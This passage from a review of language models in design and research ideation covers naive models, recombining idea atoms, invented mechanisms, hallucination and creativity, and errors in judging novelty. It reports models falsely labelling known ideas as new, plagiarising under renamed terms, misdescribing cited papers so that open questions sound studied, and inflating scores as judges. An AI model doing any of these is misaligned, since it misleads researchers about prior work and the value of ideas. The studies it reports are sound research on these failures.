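Each naive model then proposed 32 ideas for each of three problems in its missing subject. An ordinary model of the same size did the same, both with and without an instruction to pretend it had never heard of the subject. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as a mentor and developed every idea into a concrete proposal. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, utility and feasibility.

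| Subject | One billion parameters | Seven billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dental hygiene | Naive ideas more novel | Naive ideas more novel |
| Neuroevolution | No clear difference | Naive ideas more novel |
| Vaccination | Not tested | Naive ideas more novel |
| Backpropagation | Not tested | No clear difference |

Among the dental ideas, for example, the ordinary small model suggested a floss holder and a Bluetooth toothbrush, both variants of known products, while the naive one suggested a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around with the tongue to clean the teeth. The naive model's ideas were less feasible at first, but the mentor closed that gap and they remained more novel. Telling the small model to pretend was a poor substitute, since it sometimes did not follow the instruction or simply defined a toothbrush.

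The failures on harder subjects suggest that a model needs enough general ability to benefit from its ignorance. D'Ambrosio and colleagues expect larger naive models to benefit more, which is plausible but untested. An ordinary seven-billion-parameter model is also a weak baseline. Because Gemini always worked from one of the small models' ideas, these comparisons don't show that the combination outperforms Gemini alone.

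The scores also call for caution because they come from a language model rather than dentists or engineers. A naive model can reinvent an existing product, just as a person can. One vaccination idea, a patch that monitors exposure to viruses, became a lapel pin with a biosensor, which is close to the familiar habit of adding a sensor.

The mentor's behaviour is good evidence that fixation can return after the first idea. Gemini tended to replace unconventional ideas with ones it rated as better, until the researchers told it to follow the idea it was given. When an idea contained several directions, they also had to tell it to develop the most interesting one, because it would otherwise choose the most standard one.

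### Combinations unlikely to occur to scientists

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, left the model's knowledge intact but did not let it choose what to combine. They collected 16,068 papers on language models and used a model to extract short statements of method from each. They then grouped similar statements into 273 recurring building blocks, which they call idea atoms. A new research direction is a set of three atoms, so there are about 3.35 million possible directions.

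Two small networks score each set $S$. The coherence network learns which atoms appear together in papers. The availability network learns which atoms belong to the same researcher's work, and from this estimates how close a set lies to what groups of existing authors already do. With both scores standardised, the ranking is

$$F_\beta(S) = (1-\beta)\, z_C(S) + \beta\, z_U(S),$$

where $z_C$ is coherence and $z_U$ is unavailability. At $\beta = 0$ the method picks the sets that look most like real papers, and at $\beta = 1$ the sets that researchers are least likely to think of. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 and had Claude Opus 4.7 write up the 300 best sets as research ideas. For comparison, they let Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose their own sets from the same 273 atoms. A near-duplicate in the table is a set that shares at least two atoms with another set from the same source.

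| How the 300 sets were chosen | Vendi score | Sets with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by coherence and unavailability | 225 | 51% |
| Claude, all in one session | 198 | 82% |
| Gemini, all in one session | 183 | 94% |
| Gemini, separate sessions | 97 | 94% |
| Claude, separate sessions | 57 | 96% |
| At random | 250 | 8% |

Most of the apparent advantage over Claude disappears when Claude is shown its earlier choices. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave both the ranked ideas and Claude's separate-session ideas an average quality score of 4.03, and random ideas 3.75. Ten ideas from each source are too few to show that even the random ideas differ in quality from the others.

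In a further experiment, an automated pipeline refined ten ideas from each source, carried out small experiments on them and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were initially about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of the ten final reports were about it. None of the reports on the ranked ideas were about interpretability.

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict later research. They rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025, ranked 1.14 million sets and compared the top 10,000 with the 2,424 sets found in papers from 2025. Ranking by coherence alone recovered 762 of them, against about 21 expected by chance, but most of those 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 sets that were new in 2025, coherence alone recovered 29. Giving unavailability a weight of 0.4 raised this to 40, compared with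 12 expected by chance.

At a weight of 0.6, closer to the 0.7 used for the generated ideas, the number fell to 16, hardly better than chance. A low score is hard to interpret because a direction that scientists are unlikely to think of is also unlikely to appear in the next year's papers. The test provides stronger evidence for moderate departures from familiar work than for the larger ones the method is meant to find.

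Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the method, by design, can only recombine atoms already in the literature. In Boden's terms, it is purely combinational. A designer could try the same approach with working principles taken from patents and would get more than variants. But coherence would then mean only that the principles tend to appear in the same patents, which is weak evidence that a device combining them would work.

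## Invented mechanisms in generated concepts

A reader can check a model's answer to a factual question against existing knowledge. A new concept is supposed to go beyond that knowledge, so it isn't a hallucination just because no textbook or patent contains it. The useful test is whether its mechanism rests on established principles, which doesn't depend on whether the concept is new.

*AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a system that generates and carries out research ideas, sets three conditions for calling an idea grounded. The idea's motivation must be traceable to the available sources, a "meaningful mechanism rather than superficial association" must connect it to the subject, and an experiment must be able to test its central hypothesis. The vibrating ceramic soup lining meets the third condition, since anyone could line a cup and measure the temperature, but it fails the second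 because its explanation uses real physics terms without naming a known process that would keep the heat in.

Some mechanisms contradict established physics, and an expert can reject them from the description alone. Others lack support, but a few of those will turn out to be right. Alfred Wegener argued for continental drift decades before geologists agreed on what could move a continent. The test therefore shows how much support a mechanism has now, which a designer needs to know when choosing between concepts.

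### Why models give confident explanations without support

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, text prediction, a model can learn recurring patterns such as grammar, but a detail that appears only once gives it nothing to generalise from. The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the example that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

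Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who train models to do well on such tests reward guessing.

This account concerns questions with correct answers, but it suggests that an explanation of a new product is most likely to go wrong on details that rarely appear in the training text. That text covers the general principles of insulation many times, but it may mention the melting behaviour of a particular wax only once. A request for ten concepts also gives the model little reason to stop at six, even if it can't explain how the other four would work.

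Models may invent mechanisms partly because they don't act on information they have. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten fairly small models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before the first word of each answer, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. The difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that favour answering acted early, while those that favour abstaining acted later and often too weakly. The experiments did not test whether models also carry a signal that a proposed mechanism is groundless.

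### Plausible and groundless concepts in *Beyond Noise*

*Beyond Noise* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with two ideas for a refrigerator. One is a lining that absorbs ethylene. Ripening fruit gives off this gas, which speeds up ripening, so removing it should keep the fruit fresh for longer. The other is a coating of ferroelectric polymer whose electric field induces "cellular dormancy" in stored produce. Ferroelectric polymers and dormant cells both exist, but the description gives no known process by which such a coating would make the cells of stored produce dormant. The lining is a rather safe example, since shops already sell ethylene absorbers for storing fruit.

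To find out how often models produce each kind, Yan and colleagues collected 150 technical concepts from each of three fields: communications, electromagnetics and AI. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-max each generated 24 new concepts from every starting concept, which made 32,400 in total. They used two methods:

- In direct generation, the model received a concept's name and definition and a request for a related new concept, either within the same field or combined with another field.
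- In the structured method, the model split the concept into elements and scored each for its potential to yield something new. It then redesigned the three best elements, or replaced them with counterparts from another field, and rebuilt the concept.

Direct generation usually moved further from the starting concept, as measured by embedding distance. The structured method generally kept more of its key terms.

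Eight researchers then rated 360 of the concepts, with three of them scoring each concept from 1 to 5 for novelty and plausibility. Of these, 279 (77.5%) had an average novelty score below 4. About one in five of the 81 remaining concepts also averaged at least 4 for plausibility. These 17 concepts made up 4.7% of all those rated, and the 64 that were novel but less plausible made up 17.8%.

The result depends on how much plausibility counts as enough.

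| Minimum plausibility score | Novel and plausible | Novel but below the minimum | Plausible share of novel concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20 | 61 | 25% |
| 4.0 | 17 | 64 | 21% |
| 4.5 | 6 | 75 | 7% |

Yan and colleagues chose 4 as the threshold because a score of 3 still allows minor flaws, such as a logical leap or a misused term. Some of the 64 concepts they call groundless may therefore have had only minor flaws. But most of the novel concepts fell short under all three thresholds.

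One of the groundless concepts received the maximum score for novelty and the minimum for plausibility. It was a standard method of correcting errors in transmitted data, with the added claim that quantum entanglement would make the correction instantaneous. This is impossible because entanglement alone can't transmit information.

A concept from the plausible group has the opposite weakness. It combines a neural network with the split-step method, which calculates how a wave travels by alternating between two simpler calculations. The concept matches those steps to the network's layers. Yan and colleagues support the concept by citing a 2024 paper showing that the same kind of splitting can guide the design of a network. That paper is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also shows that other researchers had already published something similar.

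All eight raters belonged to the team that wrote the paper. They rated the concepts blind, but they had an interest in finding some both novel and plausible. With only 17 such concepts, a few generous scores would change the result noticeably. The ratings are opinions about short descriptions, and nobody built or simulated the concepts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may produce a different share of plausible concepts.

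### Recovering concepts published after training

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a model could arrive at ideas that researchers published only later. They took 20 concepts from papers published in 2024 or later and split each into its two parent ideas, one from wireless communication and one from AI. GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021, then combined every communication idea with every AI idea, giving 400 concepts. For 17 of the 20 original pairs (85%), GPT-4o judged that the new concept matched the published one.

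Choosing what to combine is often the hard part of this kind of invention, and the experiment supplied the pairs. One of the published concepts uses Mamba, a type of neural network for long sequences, to predict the behaviour of a radio channel. A model given "channel prediction" and "Mamba" has few other sensible things to propose. Mamba and at least two of the other AI ideas appeared after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so the model may have produced some matches by simply joining the names. GPT-4o compared each new concept only with the published concept from the same pair, so the experiment doesn't show how often GPT-4o would have reported a match with a published concept from a different pair.

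GPT-4o gave the other 383 concepts an average plausibility score of 3.23 out of 4. Yan and colleagues infer that many are probably both novel and plausible. But the scoring guide defines a 3 as an acceptable combination with "limited novelty", so the average doesn't support that inference.

The 85% figure shows that a model can describe a sensible combination when given the right parts, but it is little evidence that the model would have found those parts itself.

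### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In their first study, Si and colleagues asked reviewers to judge written research proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out some of those proposals, 24 from the agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random proposal from among them, without knowing its source. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing whose ideas they were.

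The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every score, significantly more than the human ideas did. They clearly lost their lead and ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

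Reviewers' comments explain much of the drop. Those who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting the result would be, while those who read the finished paper could see whether it had worked. One AI proposal, for example, described "Empathetic Cascading Networks", which turned out to be little better than a basic prompt for empathy. The agent was also worse at planning within a budget. The researchers replaced human evaluations with automatic ones in six of its proposals, but the result was much the same when Si and colleagues left those six out.

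Sound reasoning can also lead to failed experiments, so a method that fails isn't necessarily a hallucination. But proposals' scores were mostly poor predictors of the finished projects' scores. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to become projects rated less exciting. If experts can't tell from a proposal whether a method will work, they may also overlook an invented mechanism. The study covered only methods of prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to product design.

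In a follow-up, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and used an automated system instead of human researchers to turn written ideas into code, run the experiments and return the results. Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 proposed ideas for two problems and revised them over ten rounds. The best idea for improving a small model's mathematics raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution at 68.8%. The best idea for training a small language model faster cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

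Testing had filtered out ideas that didn't work. Si and colleagues then used the experimental results as a reward to train another model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not, because the reward made it fixate on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

### Language models as critics of feasibility

Experiments are expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to judge whether an idea is feasible. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) lists this, along with simulation and experiment, as a common way to measure feasibility.

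A model's ratings of a generated concept depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *Beyond Noise*, average scores were above 4.3 out of 5 when the prompt asked a model to explain how a new concept could have developed from the original and rate how plausible that was. They fell to between 2.5 and 3.0 when the prompt asked for problems with the new concept and a rating of its feasibility. The average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of plausibility, but Yan and colleagues warn that the scores often vary too little between concepts to separate plausible ideas from implausible ones.

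*Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) found a related weakness when it tested whether models could recognise the intentions behind an engineering design. The models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, struggled most to spot absurd designs, and most accepted solutions that were technically valid but unsuitable for the purpose. A check of the physics alone would miss this error. For example, it would not rule out a vacuum-walled soup cup as heavy as a brick.

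### Simulated and physical tests of designs

Simulation is a more dependable check on the properties it covers. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced tests in nine fields, including structural design and analogue circuits, in which scripts simulate a design or check it against its requirements. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) shows that looking at a design isn't enough, because some machines that looked sensible failed in simulation due to small geometric or mechanical faults, while some odd-looking ones scored well.

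*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 feasible design goals and 25 impossible ones in subjects such as drones, electrical filters and drug particles. Each impossible goal sounded reasonable but broke a physical limit. Working alone, the model produced a valid design for only 26 of the feasible goals. For seven of the impossible ones, it produced a design that passed the automatic checker, so passing did not mean that a design met its goal.

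Current models do much better on some tests. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), agents in 11 configurations each worked on 16 physical design tasks. Of their 176 final designs, 70 (about 40%) were invalid or ineligible, but GPT-6 Astra submitted an eligible design for every task, and only one design from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 violated a physical constraint. Eligible designs meet the conditions for scoring but aren't necessarily good.

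Reviews of the agents' work most often found errors of execution, many of which didn't involve invented mechanisms. But one agent called a thermal calibration exact after treating a heat source in isolation, although the design's thirty heated zones affected one another. This error is subtler than the error about the ceramic lining. Heat conduction is real and the calculation may have been correct for one zone, but it didn't justify the claim about the whole design.

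Some teams have built the designs. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), agents designed robots to get past obstacles. Most designs that passed in simulation also passed as real machines, though fewer did on the harder levels. The agents received video of the failures and redesigned the robots. When the video didn't show the cause, a new design had to work in simulation across a range of values for uncertain properties such as friction and motor torque. This removed most of the real failures, but four redesigned robots still failed.

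The agents relied heavily on wheels, a familiar solution. Of 120 final designs, 87 had wheels and eight had treads. Wheeled robots passed 79% of their tasks, compared with 44% for the 25 robots with legs, rotors or arms. The agents tended to use those alternatives where an obstacle required them, so harder tasks may account for much of the gap. Still, a designer who wants a working robot has good reason to start with wheels, even if the result looks like fixation.

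*Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) reports on continuum robots, which are flexible arms that bend along their length. The researchers built three designs that had performed well in simulation, and all three worked. They had defined the possible designs with physical feasibility in mind, which left the language model little room to invent a mechanism. The built robots still differed from the simulated ones, and the researchers concluded that they needed stricter models of how the motors move the arm.

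These tests mainly show whether known components will work together. A concept that depends on an unknown effect, such as cellular dormancy, can't be simulated until someone writes equations for the effect, and a model could invent those too. Limiting a model to parts that a workshop can make avoids many invented mechanisms but also excludes any concept that needs a part nobody has made.

### Whether hallucination helps creativity

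Several researchers argue that hallucination can be useful in creative work. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) suggests that tests of creativity may overlook its contribution and proposes a score that combines hallucination and creativity. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Yan and colleagues use the term "unverifiable hallucination" for any output that existing evidence can neither confirm nor refute. By that definition, the ethylene lining is a hallucination, and some hallucinations are bound to be good ideas. If the term covers only mechanisms with no basis in established knowledge, the lining does not count, and their 17 plausible concepts are not evidence that false explanations are useful.

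In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly by applying three methods of reducing hallucination to models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were programming problems and short stories.

| Method | How it works | Effect on divergent creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | The model writes questions to check its draft, answers them and revises | Usually a rise, of up to about 12.5% |
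| Contrasting layers | The program favours predictions that emerge late in the network | Usually a fall, of up to about 8% |
| Retrieval | The program adds relevant documents to the prompt | Little consistent change |

Asking the model to check its own draft usually increased variety, perhaps because the questions led it to other solutions. If creativity depended on hallucination, all three methods should have reduced creativity. But the measures were fairly weak. The programming score counts techniques absent from a set of human solutions, whether or not the program works, and the story score counts distinct sequences of words. Banerjee and colleagues did not test product or engineering design.

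There is better evidence that unusual ideas tend to be harder to carry out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plotted the expert ratings from Si and colleagues' first study and found that the more novel proposals tended to receive lower scores for feasibility. It also compared five ways to generate ideas, using GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. No method had both the highest originality and the highest feasibility with either model. An idea far from existing practice naturally has less evidence behind it, so these results don't mean that false statements make ideas more original.

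An invented mechanism can still help a designer who recognises it as invented. There is no known way for the polymer coating to make produce dormant, but the idea may lead someone to ask how else to slow ripening. Warehouses do this by lowering the oxygen around stored apples, which keeps them fresh for months. The useful part of the concept was its goal, which the model could have suggested without a false explanation.

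In *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction*, Galitsky (2026) proposes repairing concepts that contain invented mechanisms rather than discarding them. The method looks for the best available explanation of how a concept could work and checks that explanation against known constraints. Galitsky reports that the method increased the yield of feasible and non-trivial inventions on a specially assembled dataset. This result is better evidence for adding checks after generation than for leaving hallucinations alone.

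Whether a supply of speculative concepts is worth having depends on the cost of checking them. If a share $q$ of the concepts is sound, each check costs $c$ and a sound concept is worth $v$, checking pays on average when

$$qv > c, \quad \text{or} \quad v > \frac{c}{q}.$$

With 17 plausible concepts out of 81, finding one takes about 4.8 checks on average, so a sound concept has to be worth at least that much checking. Under the strictest threshold, which six of the 81 met, it takes 13.5 checks. That is little work if a program can simulate each concept in a second. If every check took 103 hours, like the average project in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, finding one plausible concept at the 17-in-81 rate would take nearly 500 hours. Finding one that works could take even longer, because some concepts that raters find plausible won't work.

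It therefore makes sense to start with the easiest checks. A designer can ask the model to name the physical principle behind each concept and to predict something measurable, such as how many degrees the soup will cool in an hour. The model may invent that answer too, but an engineer can compare a specific number with a calculation before anyone makes a cup.

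## Mistaken statements about whether an idea is new

A language model can propose a concept with a sound mechanism but falsely claim that it is new, as with the "first" self-heating soup cup. Models also tell users that an open question is largely settled. These mistakes can lead people to spend months duplicating existing work or to abandon work that would have been new.

### How a false claim of novelty arises

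A language model learns a great deal in training but keeps no dependable record of where each piece of knowledge came from. It can therefore describe a quicklime heater without connecting it to the cans that already use one, much as a person with cryptomnesia repeats a forgotten idea. It may also rename old parts. If it calls the quicklime pouch a "thermal bloom chamber", neither the user nor a search engine is likely to connect it with existing products. A model with a search tool can also search badly, find nothing and report that no similar product exists. In all three cases, the model tells the user with the same confidence that the idea is new.

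### Earlier papers behind generated proposals

Reviewers rated the proposals from Si and colleagues' research agent as more novel than those of human experts. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of them with the same agent, and Si and colleagues had published four as examples. The other ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that takes a project from idea to finished manuscript. The experts gave a 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and a 4 if a significant portion came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote those earlier papers to check every score of 4 or 5.

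Gupta and Pruthi got confirmation from the original authors for 12 of the 50 cases (24%), including seven with a score of 5. The share rises to 36% if the cases they couldn't confirm are included. The confirmed cases include two of the four examples from Si and colleagues and three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

One of those examples shows how renaming works. The proposal was to use "semantic resonance" to estimate how uncertain a language model is, and one step was to build a "resonance graph". An expert matched the method part by part to a 2023 paper, where the same object goes by its ordinary name, "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. Its authors agreed that the methods matched. The reviewers in the original study had missed this, probably because they were judging how novel the proposal seemed rather than looking for its source.

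The 24% figure may be too high, since experts who are told to find copying may see too much of it. In four cases, the source authors lowered the score by at least two points, though they could also be biased because they were judging whether somebody had copied them. There was no comparison group of human proposals, and people also repeat earlier work without knowing it. The study also can't show how the overlap came about. The agent retrieves papers before it writes, so it could have taken a method from its prompt, recalled one from training or rediscovered it independently.

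The agent's filter for this problem used a language model to search the database Semantic Scholar, pick the ten most similar papers and compare each with the proposal. The copied proposals had passed the filter. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and tested several detectors on them.

| Detector | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
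| Model receives the source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model searches Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model relies on memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they were given the source, so they missed copies mostly because their searches didn't find the source. If Claude compared papers equally well in both tests, its search found the right paper only about 58% of the time. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a tool for searching scientific literature, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

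These percentages count only hits. Every test proposal was a copy, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. They do show how little an empty search result means. Let $\pi$ be the share of ideas that have a close predecessor and $d$ the share of those that a check detects. If the check never raises a false alarm, the probability that an idea it passes still has a predecessor is

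$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + 1 - \pi}.$$

If half of all ideas have a predecessor and the check detects 51.3% of those, about a third of the ideas that pass also have a predecessor.

### The AI Scientist and later systems

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, for ways to save energy in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The system generated ten ideas and labelled them all novel, along with the two ideas the researchers had supplied as starting points.

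Several of the ideas that the AI Scientist labelled novel were well known. One was micro-batching, which processes training examples in small groups. Another was adaptive learning rates, which the researchers had supplied as a starting point, knowing that it wasn't new. Their other starting point was e-fold cross-validation, a recent way of testing a model with fewer repetitions. Earlier papers on it were available on Semantic Scholar, but the AI Scientist labelled the idea novel and did not cite them in its manuscript. Those papers used exactly the same name for the method, so renaming can't explain the mistake.

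The procedure favours the label "novel" because the model marks an idea as new if it finds no clear match. The model writes keyword queries, reads up to ten results for each and can repeat this up to ten times. Beel and colleagues tested only one subject with one set of starting ideas, and the system had sometimes rejected an idea in earlier trials, so the result doesn't give a general error rate.

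Later systems changed this step. The second version of the AI Scientist has the model reflect on its ideas but doesn't issue a final verdict on novelty. CoI-Agent rejects an idea that is too close to earlier work and generates a replacement. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each claimed contribution separately and naming the earlier paper that contains it. A proposal can then pass even if part of it is old, which is true of most good research.

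Liu and colleagues also ran several existing checks with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave each a fixed list of papers to search. The original AI Scientist's check now caught all 380 disguised copies of published papers, but it also rejected 52% of 400 ideas that were absent from the earlier papers and that researchers later published at least in part. The second version's check gave no verdict, so Liu and colleagues added one. It caught 95% of the copies and rejected 39% of the later-published ideas. The list always contained the source of the disguised copy, so the audit is weak evidence of whether these systems would find it in an open search.

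### Open questions that sound partly studied

A model can also understate how new an idea is without rejecting it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that models advising researchers often make an open question sound partly studied. Zyskind took 40 questions from highly rated papers at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches, so the right answer was that nobody had studied the question.

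Each model answered in two ways. In one session, a user about to start a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In a separate session, the model had to answer yes or no from the papers it had found the first time. Two other models then labelled each ordinary answer as "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer counted as open only if it said that the question was unstudied and its account of earlier work agreed with that. Zyskind defines the reporting gap as

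$$\Delta = 100\,[\Pr(J = \text{no}) - \Pr(C = \text{open})],$$

where $J$ is the forced judgement and $C$ the label of the ordinary answer.

| Model | Judged unstudied when forced | Said so plainly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
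| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions correctly but gave a plain answer to only three. The models also recognised most of the studied questions in another test, so they weren't simply answering "no" to everything. When a question had been studied and the paper that answered it was available, they said so plainly in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

One question was whether a model could use a few of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they would share. GPT-6-Sol's ordinary answer about whether this had been studied began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When forced to choose, it said that the question was unstudied and put the probability of earlier work at 30%. The paper it had cited covered other privacy settings and used a much longer history of each person's decisions.

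A hedge can be right, because a question can still be open when most of the work on it is done. But the hedges often rested on false descriptions of earlier papers. In 43 cases across the 40 conference questions, models described a cited paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one main part. A separate check found that 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models that made them reread the papers, they rejected 31 of the 34.

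Much of the hedging occurs because the model is given the closest existing paper. Zyskind made new questions by taking ones that published papers had answered and changing one or two main parts, such as the method or the outcome. Each model received the original paper and three others on the same topic. When Zyskind replaced the original paper with another on the topic, hedged answers fell from 61% to 33% on average. Astra's fell from 70% to 18%, although its forced judgements hardly changed. The effect was small or absent for the three Claude models, perhaps because they remembered most of the missing papers. Across all six models, the replacement reduced hedging by 47 percentage points when the model didn't remember the original paper and by 14 when it did.

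The size of the gap depends on the set-up. When all six models received the same papers instead of searching, Astra's plain answers rose from 8% to 30%. The wording of the request also matters. Astra's gap was 98 points when asked "Is this research question novel?" On 30 other open questions, asking instead which published studies had addressed the question, and what they had found, raised Astra's plain answers from 3% to 80%.

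### Larger gaps in more capable models

Zyskind compared 22 models that received identical questions and papers. More capable models judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.65 with a public index of capability) but had larger reporting gaps (0.81). The second correlation is partly arithmetic, because a weak model that wrongly judges an open question to be already studied has no correct judgement to leave unreported, which keeps its gap small. But the share of plain answers also fell as capability rose (a correlation of −0.75 on the conference questions), so the stronger models did hedge more. The reason is unclear. Stronger models can recall more papers, but the relationship remained after Zyskind accounted for this.

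The correction uses a fixed template to build the answer from judgements the model made separately. The answer first states whether the question is open. It then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's separate check of that paper, and lists other papers as related work. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. When all six models were given the same papers, the average rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their judgement raised the average only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

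A template that prints the judgement always reports it clearly, so the 95% mostly shows that the judgement was right. When the judgement is wrong, the template states the error just as clearly. It's also uncertain how much the correction helps a reader. Zyskind used other language models as stand-ins for researchers. After a hedged answer, 84% of their recommendations were to pursue the project while explaining how it differs from earlier work, compared with 23% after an open answer. They almost never recommended dropping the project. With the corrected answers, one pair of models recommended pursuing it in this way nearly as often as before (49%, compared with 52%), while another pair did so much less often (39%, compared with 70%). Real researchers might react differently.

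### Whether both errors can hold

Models overstate the novelty of their own ideas and understate the novelty of a user's question, but these two results come from different tasks. When a model is asked for a new idea, it is likely to describe something as new, and it does not have to mention any earlier paper. A request to check the literature brings the closest papers into the conversation, and the model then has to write about them. This difference in the text in the model's context may matter more than whose idea it is.

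Liu and colleagues' audit supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both generated and judged the new ideas that the checks rejected, so a model can also dismiss its own new ideas. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the filter in Si and colleagues' agent discarded only about 1% of the agent's proposals, but in the audit it rejected 96% of the ideas that researchers later published. It also rejected 359 of the 380 disguised papers after Liu and colleagues had removed the source from the list. The audit used both a newer model and a prepared list of closely related papers, and either could have caused the higher rejection rate.

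Models may also have moved from one error towards the other over time, since Gupta and Pruthi examined documents from 2024 models, while Zyskind tested 2026 models. None of these studies had a current model propose ideas and then, in a new session, answer a user who presented the same ideas as a research question. That experiment would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model's age.

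### Praise for a user's idea

In Zyskind's results, the models made open projects sound less original than they were. This doesn't fit a simple version of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, since a sycophantic model would tell someone about to start a project that the field was open. Zyskind's request was neutral, though, and a user who describes an idea with obvious pride might get a warmer reply.

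Language models seem to rarely reject ideas when they act as judges. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write hypotheses based on puzzles from recent preprints, and asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate them. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while model judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The model judges also favoured hypotheses written by models, a preference that the scientists' ratings did not support. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36. For DeepSeek-R1, the averages were 7.30 and 6.20.

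Bao and colleagues describe the pattern as a kind of sycophancy, but their judges weren't talking to the person who had the idea. Generous scores could also come from a tendency to avoid extremes, and telling the judges to use extreme scores had little effect. A direct test of flattery would present the same idea as the user's own, as a colleague's and as a competitor's, and compare the verdicts. Until such a test is done, a user can reduce the risk by describing an idea as somebody else's and asking for the closest existing work before asking for an opinion.

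### Prior work that no search can find

Even a perfect search covers only what people have made public. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. CRISPR is a pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria that led to today's main method of gene editing. The accompanying paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes how agents surveyed genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In viruses that infect bacteria, the agents noticed a family of these enzymes next to a long series of repeated DNA units.

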